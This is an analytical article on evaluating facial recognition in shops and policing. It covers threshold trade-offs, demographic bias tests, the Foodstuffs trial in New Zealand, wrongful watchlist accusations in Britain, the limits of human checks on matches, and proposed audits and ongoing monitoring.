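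In this example, the company would wrongly approach three or four fewer shoppers but have about four more assaults, threats or other serious incidents. The averages could mislead, because staff may make more mistakes on borderline alerts and the nine wrong approaches are only the known ones. But anyone choosing a threshold makes this trade-off, and an estimate is better than none.

Old alerts can show only the misses that raising the match threshold added. They can't show a missed person on the watchlist whose face scores 85%, because that score was too low to trigger an alert at any setting Foodstuffs has used. Foodstuffs has not published an overall miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether its system recognises nine out of ten people on the watchlist or only five.

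A shop also shouldn't copy a police threshold without allowing for the length of its own watchlist. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 increased the missed-match rate by six percentage points. With a list of 10,000 faces, the higher threshold would avoid about 14 false alerts for every 100,000 people passing. With a list of 200, it would avoid about one for every 350,000, while the increase in missed matches would stay much the same. A shop with a short list and good pictures therefore has less to gain from a high threshold. This argument is weaker if the pictures are bad, because bad pictures also cause false alerts.

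### Who the false alerts fell on

At 0.56, the most permissive threshold in Mansfield's test, about one in five Black volunteers triggered a false alert, compared with one in 12 Asian volunteers and one in 57 white volunteers. This difference was statistically significant. Mansfield found no significant imbalance at 0.60 and recommended that police set the threshold at 0.60 or higher where possible.

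The evidence of fairness at a threshold of 0.60 is weaker than it appears. Only six volunteers triggered false alerts at that threshold with the standard settings, and none of them was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If false alerts had occurred at random, the chance of this would have been about 3%. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, but the same pattern appeared at the lower thresholds, where there were enough false alerts to be sure of it.

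Part of the problem is that NPL counted a system as "equitable" if it found no statistically significant difference between groups. An unfair system is therefore more likely to pass a small test than a large one. A system also passes if it produces no false alerts, as happened at a threshold of 0.64, but 4,000 walks are too few to show which groups are most affected by an error that happens once in several hundred thousand.

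There was a similar doubt about missed matches. At 0.60, with the adjusted settings, the system recognised 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else. The probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the conventional limit of 5%, so it did not count as significant. The 95% range for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points. The system may have treated Black women equally, or it may have missed them more than twice as often as other people. (NPL compared many groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one near miss of this kind isn't surprising.)

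The Metropolitan Police use thresholds of at least 0.6, typically 0.64, and say that independent testing found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at those thresholds. However, NPL broke down missed matches by group only at 0.60, and Mansfield cautions that group differences can change with the threshold.

False alerts also depend on who is on the watchlist. Mansfield estimated the rates for two imaginary lists, each modelled on one police force's arrests. At a threshold of 0.56, with a London list of 10,000 faces, the software would wrongly flag about one Black man in 1,000 and one white man in 5,800. With a South Wales list of 1,000 faces, white men had the highest rate, at about one in 32,000, compared with one in 84,000 for Black men. These estimates come from few matches. The lists probably gave different results because software tends to confuse people with others of the same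 sex and ethnicity, and most people on the South Wales list would be white.

Software that is accurate and works equally well for every group can still produce unequal results in a shop. If most people on a store's watchlist are Māori, Māori shoppers are likely to get most of the false alerts. NPL's test list had equal numbers of Black, Asian and white faces, which was right for comparing how well the software works for each group, but a shop also has to test with a watchlist like its own.

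### Later British tests

NPL has since used the same method and data to test Corsight's Apollo 4. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that NPL found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. NPL also tested a more permissive threshold of 50, but the published summary does not report the same result for that setting. Reusing the 2022 data makes it easier to compare Apollo 4 with the NEC software, but both tests therefore relied on footage from the same five sunny days.

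Essex Police also chose Corsight. The force's equality assessment, Essex Police (2026), lists the evidence it relied on, including US government test results that the supplier provided during procurement. The Cambridge researchers tested the system the force had deployed, and their study led the force to stop using the cameras. The Cambridge and NPL findings don't necessarily conflict, because the software version, threshold, cameras and weather could all have differed.

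The Cambridge test found bias in correct identifications, while false alerts were extremely rare. This bias still matters, even if nobody on a watchlist has a right to be missed. If 100 Black and 100 white offenders return to a shop, and the system recognises 60 of the Black offenders and 40 of the white ones, guards will confront 50% more Black people even though both groups behaved the same way. Black offenders will also appear to return more often in the shop's records, which could influence whom staff watch and add to the list in future. And if some people are on the watchlist wrongly, the Black people among them are more likely to be confronted than the white people.

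Essex Police revised their policies and updated the software, and by March 2026 they were preparing to use the cameras again, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC – Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026). The force believes the update has corrected the problem. Repeating the walks with the new version would test this, and would also show whether the update has introduced a new disparity.

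Searches of stored pictures have had similar problems. In NPL's 2022 test, the NEC software put the right person first in every such search, but NPL's photographers had generally retaken any bad shot. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the algorithm used for these searches was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Inspectors also found that officers had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors did not examine live facial recognition, and the forces may have used different software, but NPL's perfect score is evidently a poor guide to how searches perform with bad pictures.

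### What New Zealand did not record

No retailer is known to have published a seeded test of its own system. The two Foodstuffs cooperatives both use Imagus software from the Australian company Vix Vizion, so they could share much of the cost of a test, though each would still need to test its own cameras. Instead, Foodstuffs South Island's assessment of its planned trial cited the North Island trial as evidence that the technology worked, according to Biometric Update. That trial did not measure missed matches or differences between ethnic groups.

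The second omission is surprising, because the office of New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had voiced concern about Māori, Pasifika, Indian and Asian shoppers while he was still evaluating the trial. Yet the trial did not record the ethnicity of the people whom staff misidentified, as Consumer NZ pointed out in Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. Sagen adds that it did not record their gender either. Neither Foodstuffs nor the woman in Rotorua who argues that the technology is discriminatory can therefore use the trial's records to show whether the misidentifications followed a pattern.

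Foodstuffs said it did not collect ethnicity because of privacy. That concern is reasonable: ethnicity is sensitive, staff would often guess it wrongly, and asking a shopper for it just after wrongly accusing her would make things worse. But staff could have recorded skin tone for each of the trial's 1,742 alerts, with no name or picture attached. This would have intruded on privacy far less than the trial's 226 million face scans did, and it could have shown whether the scanning was fair to people of different skin tones.

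The company also says the software's training data included Polynesian faces. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, and only a test can measure what difference it made.

Webster approved the trial despite these gaps, but told Foodstuffs North Island to fill one of them. He expects monitoring that can evaluate "the impact of skin tone on identification accuracy and store response", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Including the store's response was wise, because staff might check an alert about a white shopper more carefully even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

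No results have appeared so far. The privacy assessment that Foodstuffs North Island issued in August 2026, 14 months after Webster's findings, contains no error rates by skin tone or ethnicity. It cites NIST's evaluation of the software's accuracy and demographic bias but gives no figures for bias. It also lists bias as something to look for in the quarterly watchlist review. Reviewers can spot an entry that keeps matching the wrong people, but they can't detect a difference in error rates between groups without knowing which groups those people belonged to.

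### How much nine mistakes can reveal

Even if Foodstuffs had recorded ethnicity, nine misidentifications would probably have been too few to reveal a serious disparity. Suppose a group makes up 20% of shoppers and staff misidentify its members at twice the rate of everyone else. For every 100 shoppers, the group contributes 20 × 2 = 40 units of risk and the other 80 shoppers contribute 80, so the group should account for 40 of every 120 misidentifications, or one third.

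An evaluator doesn't know this and has to ask whether the result could have happened by chance if the rates were equal. In that case, each misidentification would have a 20% chance of involving the group.

| Misidentifications from the group, out of nine | Chance if the rates are equal | Chance if the group's rate is double |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 26% | 62% |
| Four or more | 8.6% | 35% |
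| Five or more | 2.0% | 14% |

A standard one-sided test allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, so the evaluator can conclude that there is a disparity only after seeing five or more cases from the group. If the group's rate really is double, the evaluator will see that many cases only 14% of the time. The rest of the time, the evaluator would report no statistically significant difference, and the company might well announce that its system is fair. Even if the group's rate were four times as high, the test would detect the disparity only half the time.

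To detect a doubled error rate 80% of the time, an evaluator would need about 65 misidentifications. At the trial's pace of nine in seven months, that would take more than four years. A shop should not wrongly approach 65 people just to test whether its error rates are equal, so the evidence has to come from another source.

Even a few errors can reveal a very large disparity. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and had ten false alerts, eight of them about Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. (London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a motion praising the technology, gives 12 false alerts for 2025, perhaps because it covers a slightly different period.) The force said the sample was very small and the imbalances were not statistically significant.

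The sample is small, but the second claim is hard to accept if it compares the people wrongly flagged with everyone who walked past. If false alerts were random among passers-by, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be about Black people would be less than 5%, unless Black people made up at least 49% of the crowd. That could be true at some locations but is unlikely for London as a whole. The force may have used a different comparison group, such as the people on its watchlist. If most of them are Black, that could explain the imbalance, but the innocent people the system flagged would still be mostly Black.

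Ten false alerts among three million faces is about one in 300,000, so the risk of any one passer-by being falsely flagged was very small, whatever their ethnicity.

### Three ways to get the evidence

A shop could run a seeded test, rate the skin tone of people who trigger alerts, or compare stores in different areas, but each method measures something different.

| | Seeded volunteers | Skin tone on alert pictures | Stores by area |
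|---|---|---|---|
| Missed matches by group | Yes | No | No |
| False alerts by group | Only with a very long test list | Yes | Roughly |
| How staff treat each group | Not unless the test includes them | Yes | Roughly |
| New data about ordinary shoppers | None, if the store is closed | One rating per alert and a sample for comparison | None |
| Main weakness | Easier conditions than real life | Skin tone is not ethnicity | Stores differ in other ways |

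Only the seeded test can measure missed matches. It needs more volunteers to detect a smaller gap between groups. If results vary between people as much as they did in Mansfield's test, 50 volunteers in each of two groups would reveal a gap of 13 percentage points about 80% of the time. Detecting a seven-point gap as reliably would take about 170 per group. Extra walks by the same people help much less than extra people, because some faces are harder for the software than others. In NPL's searches of stored pictures, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five different strangers.

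A shop can hold the test before opening time to avoid storing customers' faces. Recognition is too easy at an empty entrance, so some volunteers should walk in as a crowd. To measure false alerts by group, the supplier or a laboratory could replay the video against a much longer list, as NPL did.

Skin-tone ratings work better for studying false alerts, since real customers produce plenty of those. In the New Zealand trial, staff left 534 alerts unconfirmed. If all of these were false and independent, a group with double the rate would almost certainly stand out, and one with a 25% higher rate would stand out about 70% of the time. Repeated alerts about the same person would reduce these chances. At midnight, Foodstuffs deletes the face that triggered an alert, so somebody would have to rate it the same day and keep only the rating. The rater shouldn't know whether staff confirmed the match,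 as this might influence the rating. The shop would also have to rate a sample of ordinary customers under the same lights, because it can't calculate a group's error rate without knowing how many people from that group come in.

The Commissioner asked for skin-tone monitoring, but he was worried about Māori and Pacific people, and many Māori have light skin. The Federation of American Scientists points out that groups also differ in facial structure, and that researchers don't yet know which aspects of appearance cause the differences in accuracy. A shop could therefore find equal error rates for light and dark skin while its software made more mistakes with Māori faces. A seeded test avoids this problem because volunteers can state their own ethnicity.

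Comparing stores by area takes the least work of the three, because a chain already has its alert records and can look up who lives near each store. US regulators found a disparity between areas at Rite Aid. A high rate of false alerts in a mainly Māori suburb would justify a closer look but would not prove the software is biased. That store might have a longer watchlist, worse cameras or more visitors, and the people it wrongly flags might not be Māori. A chain should at least compare stores with similar watchlists and cameras, and count false alerts per visit. With only 25 stores, it could still miss a moderate difference.

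## Checking the watchlist and the staff's decisions

A seeded test measures only how well the software recognises people. In a working shop, staff also decide whom to put on the watchlist and, later, whom to approach. Either decision can be wrong even when the software is right, so a shop whose software passes every test could still throw out innocent customers. An evaluation therefore has to cover the whole process.

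### How people get onto a shared watchlist

Each Foodstuffs store keeps its own list, but Facewatch pools reports from the British chains it supplies. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) draws on a legal complaint by Big Brother Watch to describe how this worked in 2022. Shops appoint employees and guards to file incident reports. Each entry has a date, a photograph, a short summary of what the person is said to have done, and a name if anyone knows it. Staff could report incidents up to two years old, under categories that included "verbal abuse", "urban explorer" and "other". Some police forces can also add people, but most entries come from shops.

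Facewatch then shares an entry with other subscribers in the area. According to the complaint, the radius was eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural places. A 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, so one employee's report could lead to alerts in towns where nobody has ever seen the person.

Sharing watchlists between chains is useful because someone who steals from one may well steal from another. Facewatch says it lists only people whom a subscriber reasonably suspects of crime or disorder. Big Brother Watch (2023) objects that store employees create the lists and that there is no criminal threshold for being on one.

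Wrongful entries account for a larger share of confrontations than of the watchlist. Suppose a shop lists 200 people, two of them wrongly. A fifth of the 198 real offenders return, but both innocent people keep shopping there because they don't know they are listed. Staff will confront about 40 offenders and two innocent customers. Only 1% of the entries are wrong, but nearly 5% of the people staff confront are innocent. If the system deters offenders better and only a tenth return, that share rises to 9%.

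### Byron Long's cat treats

On 9 April 2025, Byron Long bought £7 worth of cat treats at the B&M store in Cardiff Bay. Someone with access to Facewatch reported him for stealing £75 worth of goods. When he returned on 29 April, an employee told him in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave (Shipton, 2026, *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*). The store's footage showed Long paying for the cat treats.

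Everything after the report went as intended. The software matched Long to his own picture, and staff approached the man the alert was about. Only a check of the watchlist entry could have protected him, because any employee who compared the two faces should have confirmed the match.

B&M apologised, removed Long's data from Facewatch and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch's head of incident review, Michele Bond, replied that authorised users submit the incident data and "must confirm the accuracy of the information provided". She said Facewatch had immediately suspended the user responsible.

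Requiring users to confirm their own reports is a weak safeguard, because someone who has honestly mistaken a customer for a thief will still confirm the report. Suspending the user prevents further mistakes but doesn't correct earlier ones. In the replies Shipton quotes, neither company mentions reviewing the user's other reports, which are the first place to look for more wrongful entries.

The store was due to delete the footage three days after it confronted Long, or a little over three weeks after his first visit. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, said in 2022 that the company kept repeat offenders' images for a year after the last offence, according to SmarterArticles. If an entry like Long's stays on the watchlist for a year, then for more than nine tenths of that time nobody can check it against the footage, unless the shop saves the clip.

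The two-person check on new entries at Foodstuffs North Island is a stronger safeguard. But Long's entry would probably have passed the company's quarterly review, because a clear picture of an innocent man produces no false alerts when the system matches it correctly every time he visits.

Other British shoppers have had similar experiences. In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains told Ian Clayton, a retired health and safety professional from Chester, to put everything down and leave. He rang the number on the Facewatch poster and reached a recorded message telling him to send an email. He had to make a subject access request, a formal demand for the data held about him, to learn that someone had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident (SmarterArticles). Big Brother Watch's *Wrongly accused of being a fraudster at a shop using facial recognition* (2025) describes Craig Hadley's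 case at a Sports Direct in Rotherham. Its *AI facial recognition wrongly flags a software engineer and midwife as criminals* (2026) reports that police wrongly arrested Rennea Nelson, a midwife who was six months pregnant, after a B&M store in Essex falsely accused her of shoplifting.

A shopper can't tell a wrongful watchlist entry from a false alert. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* reports that staff at a Budgens told a woman to leave for stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she and her husband had not been to the shop for months. The shop could find out which mistake it has to fix by looking at the picture in the entry. If the picture shows her, the entry is wrong, and if it shows someone else, the alert was false.

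### What the Information Commissioner found at Facewatch

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sent Facewatch its findings on 9 February 2022, five months before Big Brother Watch's complaint. It concluded that the company had failed to balance its own and its subscribers' interests against people's rights and freedoms. The regulator's closing letter, ICO (2023), lists eight parts of the law that it had told Facewatch it had breached:

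- the principles of lawfulness, fairness and transparency, of using data only for its stated purpose, and of keeping it no longer than necessary;
- the requirement to have a lawful basis for using the data at all;
- the extra rules for sensitive data such as biometrics, for data about crime, and for the use of sensitive data to prevent unlawful acts;
- the protection of children, which the letter cites from the law's explanatory text.

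Facewatch sent more information in March and November 2022. On 28 March 2023 the ICO closed the case and decided that "regulatory action is not required". It accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate interest and that the law allows companies to use biometric data for that purpose.

The ICO blacked out the improvements in the published letter, so the public can't tell what changed. Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash* counts 12 improvements. The legible recommendations mostly concern paperwork, such as regularly reviewing the risk assessment and policies, including the privacy policy, and documenting the results.

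Facewatch responded to this outcome by announcing that a formal assessment had found it "fully compliant with UK Data Protection law". On 16 May 2023 the ICO's legal director, Emma Bate, told the company to stop making such statements because they were misleading. In her letter, which the ICO released with other correspondence, she wrote that the decision covered only certain aspects of the processing "at a moment in time". Facewatch apologised within minutes and removed the claim. The ICO also added a line to its blog post to clarify the limits of its decision.

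Big Brother Watch sees the eight breaches as the important part. Facewatch, replying to the 2022 complaint, said it had "always been open and collaborative with the ICO" and worked hard to balance shoppers' rights with the safety of staff and customers. The closing letter partly supports both sides. It praises Facewatch's cooperation, but the eight breaches show that the company did not balance those interests well.

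Data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, and the ICO did not list a breach of that principle. This omission is the most telling part of the findings for an evaluator, but it doesn't mean that the entries were right. The ICO based its 2022 findings on documents that Facewatch had provided, in which an entry like Long's would have looked normal. It also visited sites and interviewed people, but the letter describes no comparison of entries with footage.

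The ICO warned in 2023 that it would revisit the matter if it heard of further incidents. Shipton reports that in February 2026 it confirmed to Long that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch. It has not yet announced an outcome. Its general position remains permissive. After Asda began using the technology in 2025, an ICO spokesperson said that retailers can have a legitimate interest in it, provided that "all necessary safety checks are in place before use" (Biometric Update's *UK sees mixed messages on facial recognition in retail*). New legislation may not clarify much for shops either. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* reports that the Police Reform Bill would cover police and some safeguarding uses, with a separate code planned for businesses.

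### The woman in the Rotorua supermarket

In the Rotorua case, the watchlist entry may have been right, but staff applied it to the wrong woman. Te Ani Solomon, a Māori mother, was shopping at the New World Westend supermarket on 2 April 2024 when staff told her she had been trespassed (banned from the store). She showed identification and tried to reason with them, according to 1News' *Rotorua mother wrongly identified by supermarket as a thief* (2024). Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024) reports that the staff were looking at a phone picture of another Māori woman, who was wearing a cap. Solomon told Conchie (2024), in *Supermarket facial recognition trial*, that she felt racially discriminated against. The store called the misidentification a "genuine case of human error".

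Solomon's identification should have been useful evidence. A watchlist entry at Foodstuffs North Island can hold a name, if the store has one, and the reference number of the trespass notice. Staff could have compared the name on her card with the name on the notice. If the notice had no name, the card showed who she was but didn't prove that she wasn't the woman in the picture. A shop should tell its staff in advance what evidence would change their minds about a match, because an accused customer can't be expected to know.

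According to Sagen, the Privacy Commissioner's inquiry named unchecked, low-quality watchlist images as one of four factors behind a serious misidentification, very likely this one. The inquiry also criticised the Zebra, a smartphone-sized handheld device on which staff received the software's alerts throughout the trial. The device showed an extreme close-up of the face without hair or clothing. The Commissioner found that this made it harder for staff to locate and identify people and increased the risk of misidentification, according to interest.co.nz.

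Staff who receive an alert have to decide whether the two pictures show the same person, and then find that person among the customers. Hair and clothes are of limited use for comparing the pictures, since people change them between visits, but they are the best clue for finding the shopper, who is still wearing what she wore at the door a minute earlier. A guard who has seen only a close-up of her face has to search the aisles by face alone, and may pick the wrong customer even if the match was correct.

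A better device would show a close-up for comparing faces and a full-length picture for finding the person. The Commissioner recommended showing bigger images and notifying staff immediately of a misidentification or a skipped step. Foodstuffs now trains staff to check security footage when verifying a match, which should also help them see who the alert is about.

In December 2024 Solomon said that she would continue her discrimination case at the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024). No ruling is known. Two years after the incident, Te Ao Māori News' *Māori leaders question Bunnings facial recognition rollout* (2026) said that the software had misidentified her. This and the store's explanation can both be right, because the software may have raised a false alert that staff then accepted.

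### Two men at Sainsbury's

Warren Rajah's experience at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle shows the second task going wrong. Three employees approached him, and one looked back and forth between a phone and his face before nodding to her colleagues. They took his shopping and told him to leave, but the alert was about someone else. "This was not an issue with the facial recognition technology in use", Sainsbury's said, "but a case of the wrong person being approached in store" (SmarterArticles). To prove he was not on any list, Rajah had to send his passport and a photograph of himself to Facewatch, the company whose system had led to the accusation.

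The employee looked at Rajah's face more than once, perhaps carefully, and still reached the wrong conclusion. Requiring staff to compare the picture with the customer before speaking would not have helped, because she had just done that.

The error in Matt Arnold's case, at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich in August 2026, seems to have started earlier in the process. According to the OECD, whose monitor collects reports of harm from AI, the system itself wrongly identified him as a shoplifter. Sainsbury's suspended facial recognition at the store, which was a reasonable precaution. But if the cause was a false alert that staff failed to reject, restarting the same process would bring back the same risk.

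### Is "human error" a good answer?

Shops and suppliers blamed human error for what happened to Long, Solomon and Rajah. This diagnosis can be useful, because more accurate software would not have helped Long or Rajah. A company that responded to their complaints by buying a better algorithm would waste its money.

It is much weaker as a defence of the system. Rajah's accusers were holding a phone because the software had sent an alert. Without the alert, they would have had no reason to compare an ordinary customer with anyone. The same is true of Solomon, unless a guard independently thought she looked like the banned woman.

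Long's case is less clear. Shops kept pictures of suspected thieves on staff-room walls before they had facial recognition, and someone could have pinned up his. But an employee would have had to remember the picture three weeks later and be on duty when he came in. Foodstuffs North Island says it uses the technology partly because guards forget faces, change shifts and leave. Their forgetting also protects people who should never have been listed. Facial recognition will match people to wrongful entries as reliably as to correct ones, and a shared list makes those matches possible in shops where no guard could have remembered the face.

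So the useful question is whether staff would have approached the person without the system. The OECD monitor applies a similar test. Its entry on Arnold classes the case as an AI incident because the harm could not have happened without the system's alert, even if staff mistakes also contributed. OECD's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* adds that human review "does not negate the AI's role in causing harm". The reasoning in both explanations is sound, although a language model wrote them and they are not the OECD's official views.

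However, the second entry attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction or error". If the unnamed customer is Rajah, as seems likely, the software did not malfunction. Counting incidents in this database can show how often facial recognition was involved in a wrongful accusation, but not what to repair. A shop needs to record separately whether the accusation would have happened without the system and which step went wrong.

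A store remains responsible even if it blames an employee or a guard from an outside firm. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner made this point in a separate case about the handling of personal information, writing in *Two PAK'nSAVE stores found in breach of Privacy Act* that "outsourcing functions does not outsource accountability". A store that relies on a human check to prevent harm from false alerts has to know how well that check works.

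### How well people check a computer's match

People find it hard to match the faces of strangers, and they do not reliably catch a computer's mistakes when they see its answer first. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks* (2024), Carragher, Sturman and Hancock asked 160 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The participants then judged more pairs with help from a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Most improved, but on average they still did worse than the system alone.

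Carragher and Hancock reported the same result from five earlier experiments in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023). Participants overruled many of the system's correct answers and left many of its wrong ones uncorrected. In one version, they often failed to correct the system even though it made mistakes only on pairs that people working alone judged correctly more than 89% of the time.

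In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, and told some of them what a computer or another person had already decided. These volunteers were still comparing the faces, because they remained just as able to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. But the earlier decision changed how similar two faces had to be before they called them a match, and moved their ratings by a full step on the scale.

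Every alert in a shop is a suggestion that the faces match, so this bias pushes staff towards accepting it. Howard and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether the suggestion came from a computer or a person. If the first checker says "that's her" while handing over the device, both the alert and the first checker influence the second checker. The two checkers should record their decisions separately before discussing them.

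False alerts involve lookalikes, which are harder to judge than random pairs of faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues tested people using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants had to decide which, if any, of the faces it suggested belonged to the applicant. When the faces were of adults, they were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. A shop employee usually has only one suggested face to judge, which is easier, so the study's error rates don't apply directly to shops.

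A closer comparison comes from *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues, 2014), in which officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained. A shop would therefore do better to test its employees and choose the most accurate as checkers than to rely on a training course. *When Seeing Should Not Be Believing* (Kemp, Towell and Pike, 1997) reports an older experiment in a supermarket, where cashiers accepted more than half of the credit cards bearing someone else's photograph.

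These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the 1,208 confirmed matches in the New Zealand trial could be wrong. The estimate assumes that all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false alerts that staff rejected, and that a single checker accepts 14% of false alerts.

| How the second checker decides | Share of false alerts accepted | False alerts among the confirmed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the first | 14% | About 87 |
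| Makes errors independently of the first | 2% | About 11 |

The nine known wrong approaches fit the lower figure quite well, but there may have been others, because nobody went back to test whether the confirmed matches were right. The assumptions could also be wrong in either direction. Staff work from poorer pictures than passport officers, which makes mistakes more likely, but many false alerts may have involved faces that were easy to tell apart, especially at the trial's original threshold.

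Dowsett and Burton found in *Unfamiliar face matching* (2015) that people working in pairs matched faces more accurately than individuals, so the two-person rule is sensible. Its value in a particular shop could lie anywhere between the two rows of the table, and the shop can measure it.

### How to audit the whole process

Different mistakes need different tests.

| Test | Mistake it detects | Case it might have prevented |
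|---|---|---|
| Compare watchlist entries with the original evidence | Wrongful entry | Byron Long |
| Send staff planted false alerts | Staff accept a lookalike | Te Ani Solomon |
| Have staff find a volunteer in the shop | Staff approach the wrong customer | Warren Rajah |

An auditor who did not create the watchlist entries should pick some at random and ask to see the footage or other evidence for each, to check whether it shows the person in the picture doing what they are listed for. For Facewatch, this would require the company and the shops to cooperate, because the company runs the shared list but the shops have the footage.

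Suppose the auditor checks 300 entries and finds three that are wrong. The best estimate is then that 1% of the list is wrong, with a 95% range from about 0.2% to 3%. If another 60 of the 300 have no surviving evidence, the true share in the sample could be from 1% to 21%, and the auditor should report both ends of this range. The shop should also start saving a clip with every new entry, and delete old entries that it can no longer support. Keeping clips means holding more data about suspects, but some of them will have no other way to clear themselves.

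A random sample can miss one careless employee who files a lot of reports. Whenever the auditor finds a wrongful entry, someone should check every other entry by the same person. It also makes sense to examine all entries that have led staff to confront a customer, since innocent people are likely to be overrepresented in those entries.

Staff should occasionally receive **planted false alerts** that pair two different people who look alike, without knowing that they are tests. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of baggage. The pictures must come from volunteers, and the device must reveal the test as soon as both checkers have recorded a decision, so that nobody searches for a suspect among the customers. Some planted alerts should show the same person twice, because otherwise an employee could get a perfect score by rejecting every alert.

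The pairs have to be as difficult as real false alerts. A supplier with pictures of 20,000 consenting people has about 200 million possible pairs. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, about 200 will score above the threshold, and these are the ones to use.

Spreading 200 false pairs over 25 stores would give each store eight. Over three months, at the alert rate of the New Zealand trial, staff would see about one planted alert for every four real ones, which they could manage even when busy. If staff across the chain accepted 20 of the 200, the acceptance rate would be 10%, with a 95% range of 6% to 15%. This would be precise enough to judge the chain's procedure but far too rough to compare stores. Recording each checker's decision separately would show whether the second checker catches false matches that the first misses.

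The test will probably make staff seem somewhat better at catching mismatches than they normally are. Papesh and Goldinger found in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014) that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Planted alerts make mismatches more common, and employees who know that tests exist will look harder. Since both effects should help staff catch mismatches, a shop has good reason to keep the tests going permanently.

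Planted pictures can't show whether staff would approach the right person. To test this, a volunteer on a test watchlist should walk in at a busy time, and staff should follow their normal procedure until they are about to speak to someone. An observer who knows the volunteer records whom the staff choose. The shop needs to brief staff to stop at that point and hand over to the observer, because an ordinary customer should not be accused as part of an experiment. Running the test with close-up pictures and again with full-length ones would show how much the choice of device matters.

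The record of every alert should let an auditor follow the case from the watchlist entry to its outcome: who made the entry and on what evidence, the match score, each checker's own decision, whom staff approached, what identification the person showed and how the case was resolved. If staff later discover a mistake, they should add a correction without overwriting the original decision, because overwriting it can remove a misidentification from the record of confirmed matches.

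Where a shop deletes alert pictures at midnight, as Foodstuffs does, any second judgement has to be made the same day. An experienced face examiner at head office could review a random tenth of alerts without seeing what the store decided. During the New Zealand trial, that would have been 174 alerts in seven months, or less than one a day across all 25 stores. The examiner would keep only the verdict, so the pictures could still be deleted on schedule.

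When any of these tests reveals a wrongful entry, the shop should delete every copy of it and look up the alerts it caused. Some of those alerts may have led staff to follow or turn away a customer who never complained, and the shop may be the only one able to tell that person what happened.

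## Monitoring after the trial ends

A trial measures a system in particular stores, with the watchlists, software and staff they had at the time. These keep changing after the trial ends, so the results gradually become a poorer guide to what the system is doing.

### Why a good result goes out of date

A chain will sensibly start with its most troubled stores, so expansion brings in quieter ones. The evaluator's latest estimate is that the New Zealand trial prevented between four and five serious events per store in seven months. An average Foodstuffs store probably has about nine such events in that time, so the same 16% reduction would prevent one or two. The cameras would still scan every customer, but the benefit per store would be less than half what it was in the trial.

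Watchlists also keep growing after a trial ends. Foodstuffs North Island keeps an offender's entry for up to two years, but its trial lasted seven months. If a store starts with an empty list and adds ten people a month, it has 70 entries after seven months and 240 after two years, when the oldest begin to expire.

Longer watchlists produce more false alerts. NPL tested the Corsight software that Essex Police use with lists of 1,800 and 18,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The false alert rate rose from about 1 in 57,000 with the shorter list to 1 in 5,700 with the longer one. The software recognised 89% of listed volunteers with both lists, so monitoring only that figure would not have revealed the increase in false alerts.

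New software can change every error rate, and a threshold that suited the old product may not suit the new one. Essex Police said they would set their threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally, but Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from NPL's test of a different company's software. A shop can avoid this mistake by saving the video from its seeded test and running it through each new version before installation.

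Staff may become less careful once nobody is evaluating them, and employees who learned to reject false alerts will leave. People are also more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches are rare, so if a better system produces fewer false alerts, staff may accept a larger share of those that remain.

### Facewatch's alerts to the police

A system's purpose can also widen. Facewatch's cameras have so far warned shop staff, but in July 2026 the company announced that from the autumn it would also alert the police directly when "the most serious offenders" trigger a match (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, said the alert would take four seconds on average. Civil liberties groups called the plan a "dangerous escalation".

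There is a reasonable case for sending alerts to the police, because officers can do more about a violent person than staff, who can do little except keep away. But the shop trials measured what happens when staff respond to alerts, so they cannot show whether officers would arrive in time or how often they would stop the wrong person.

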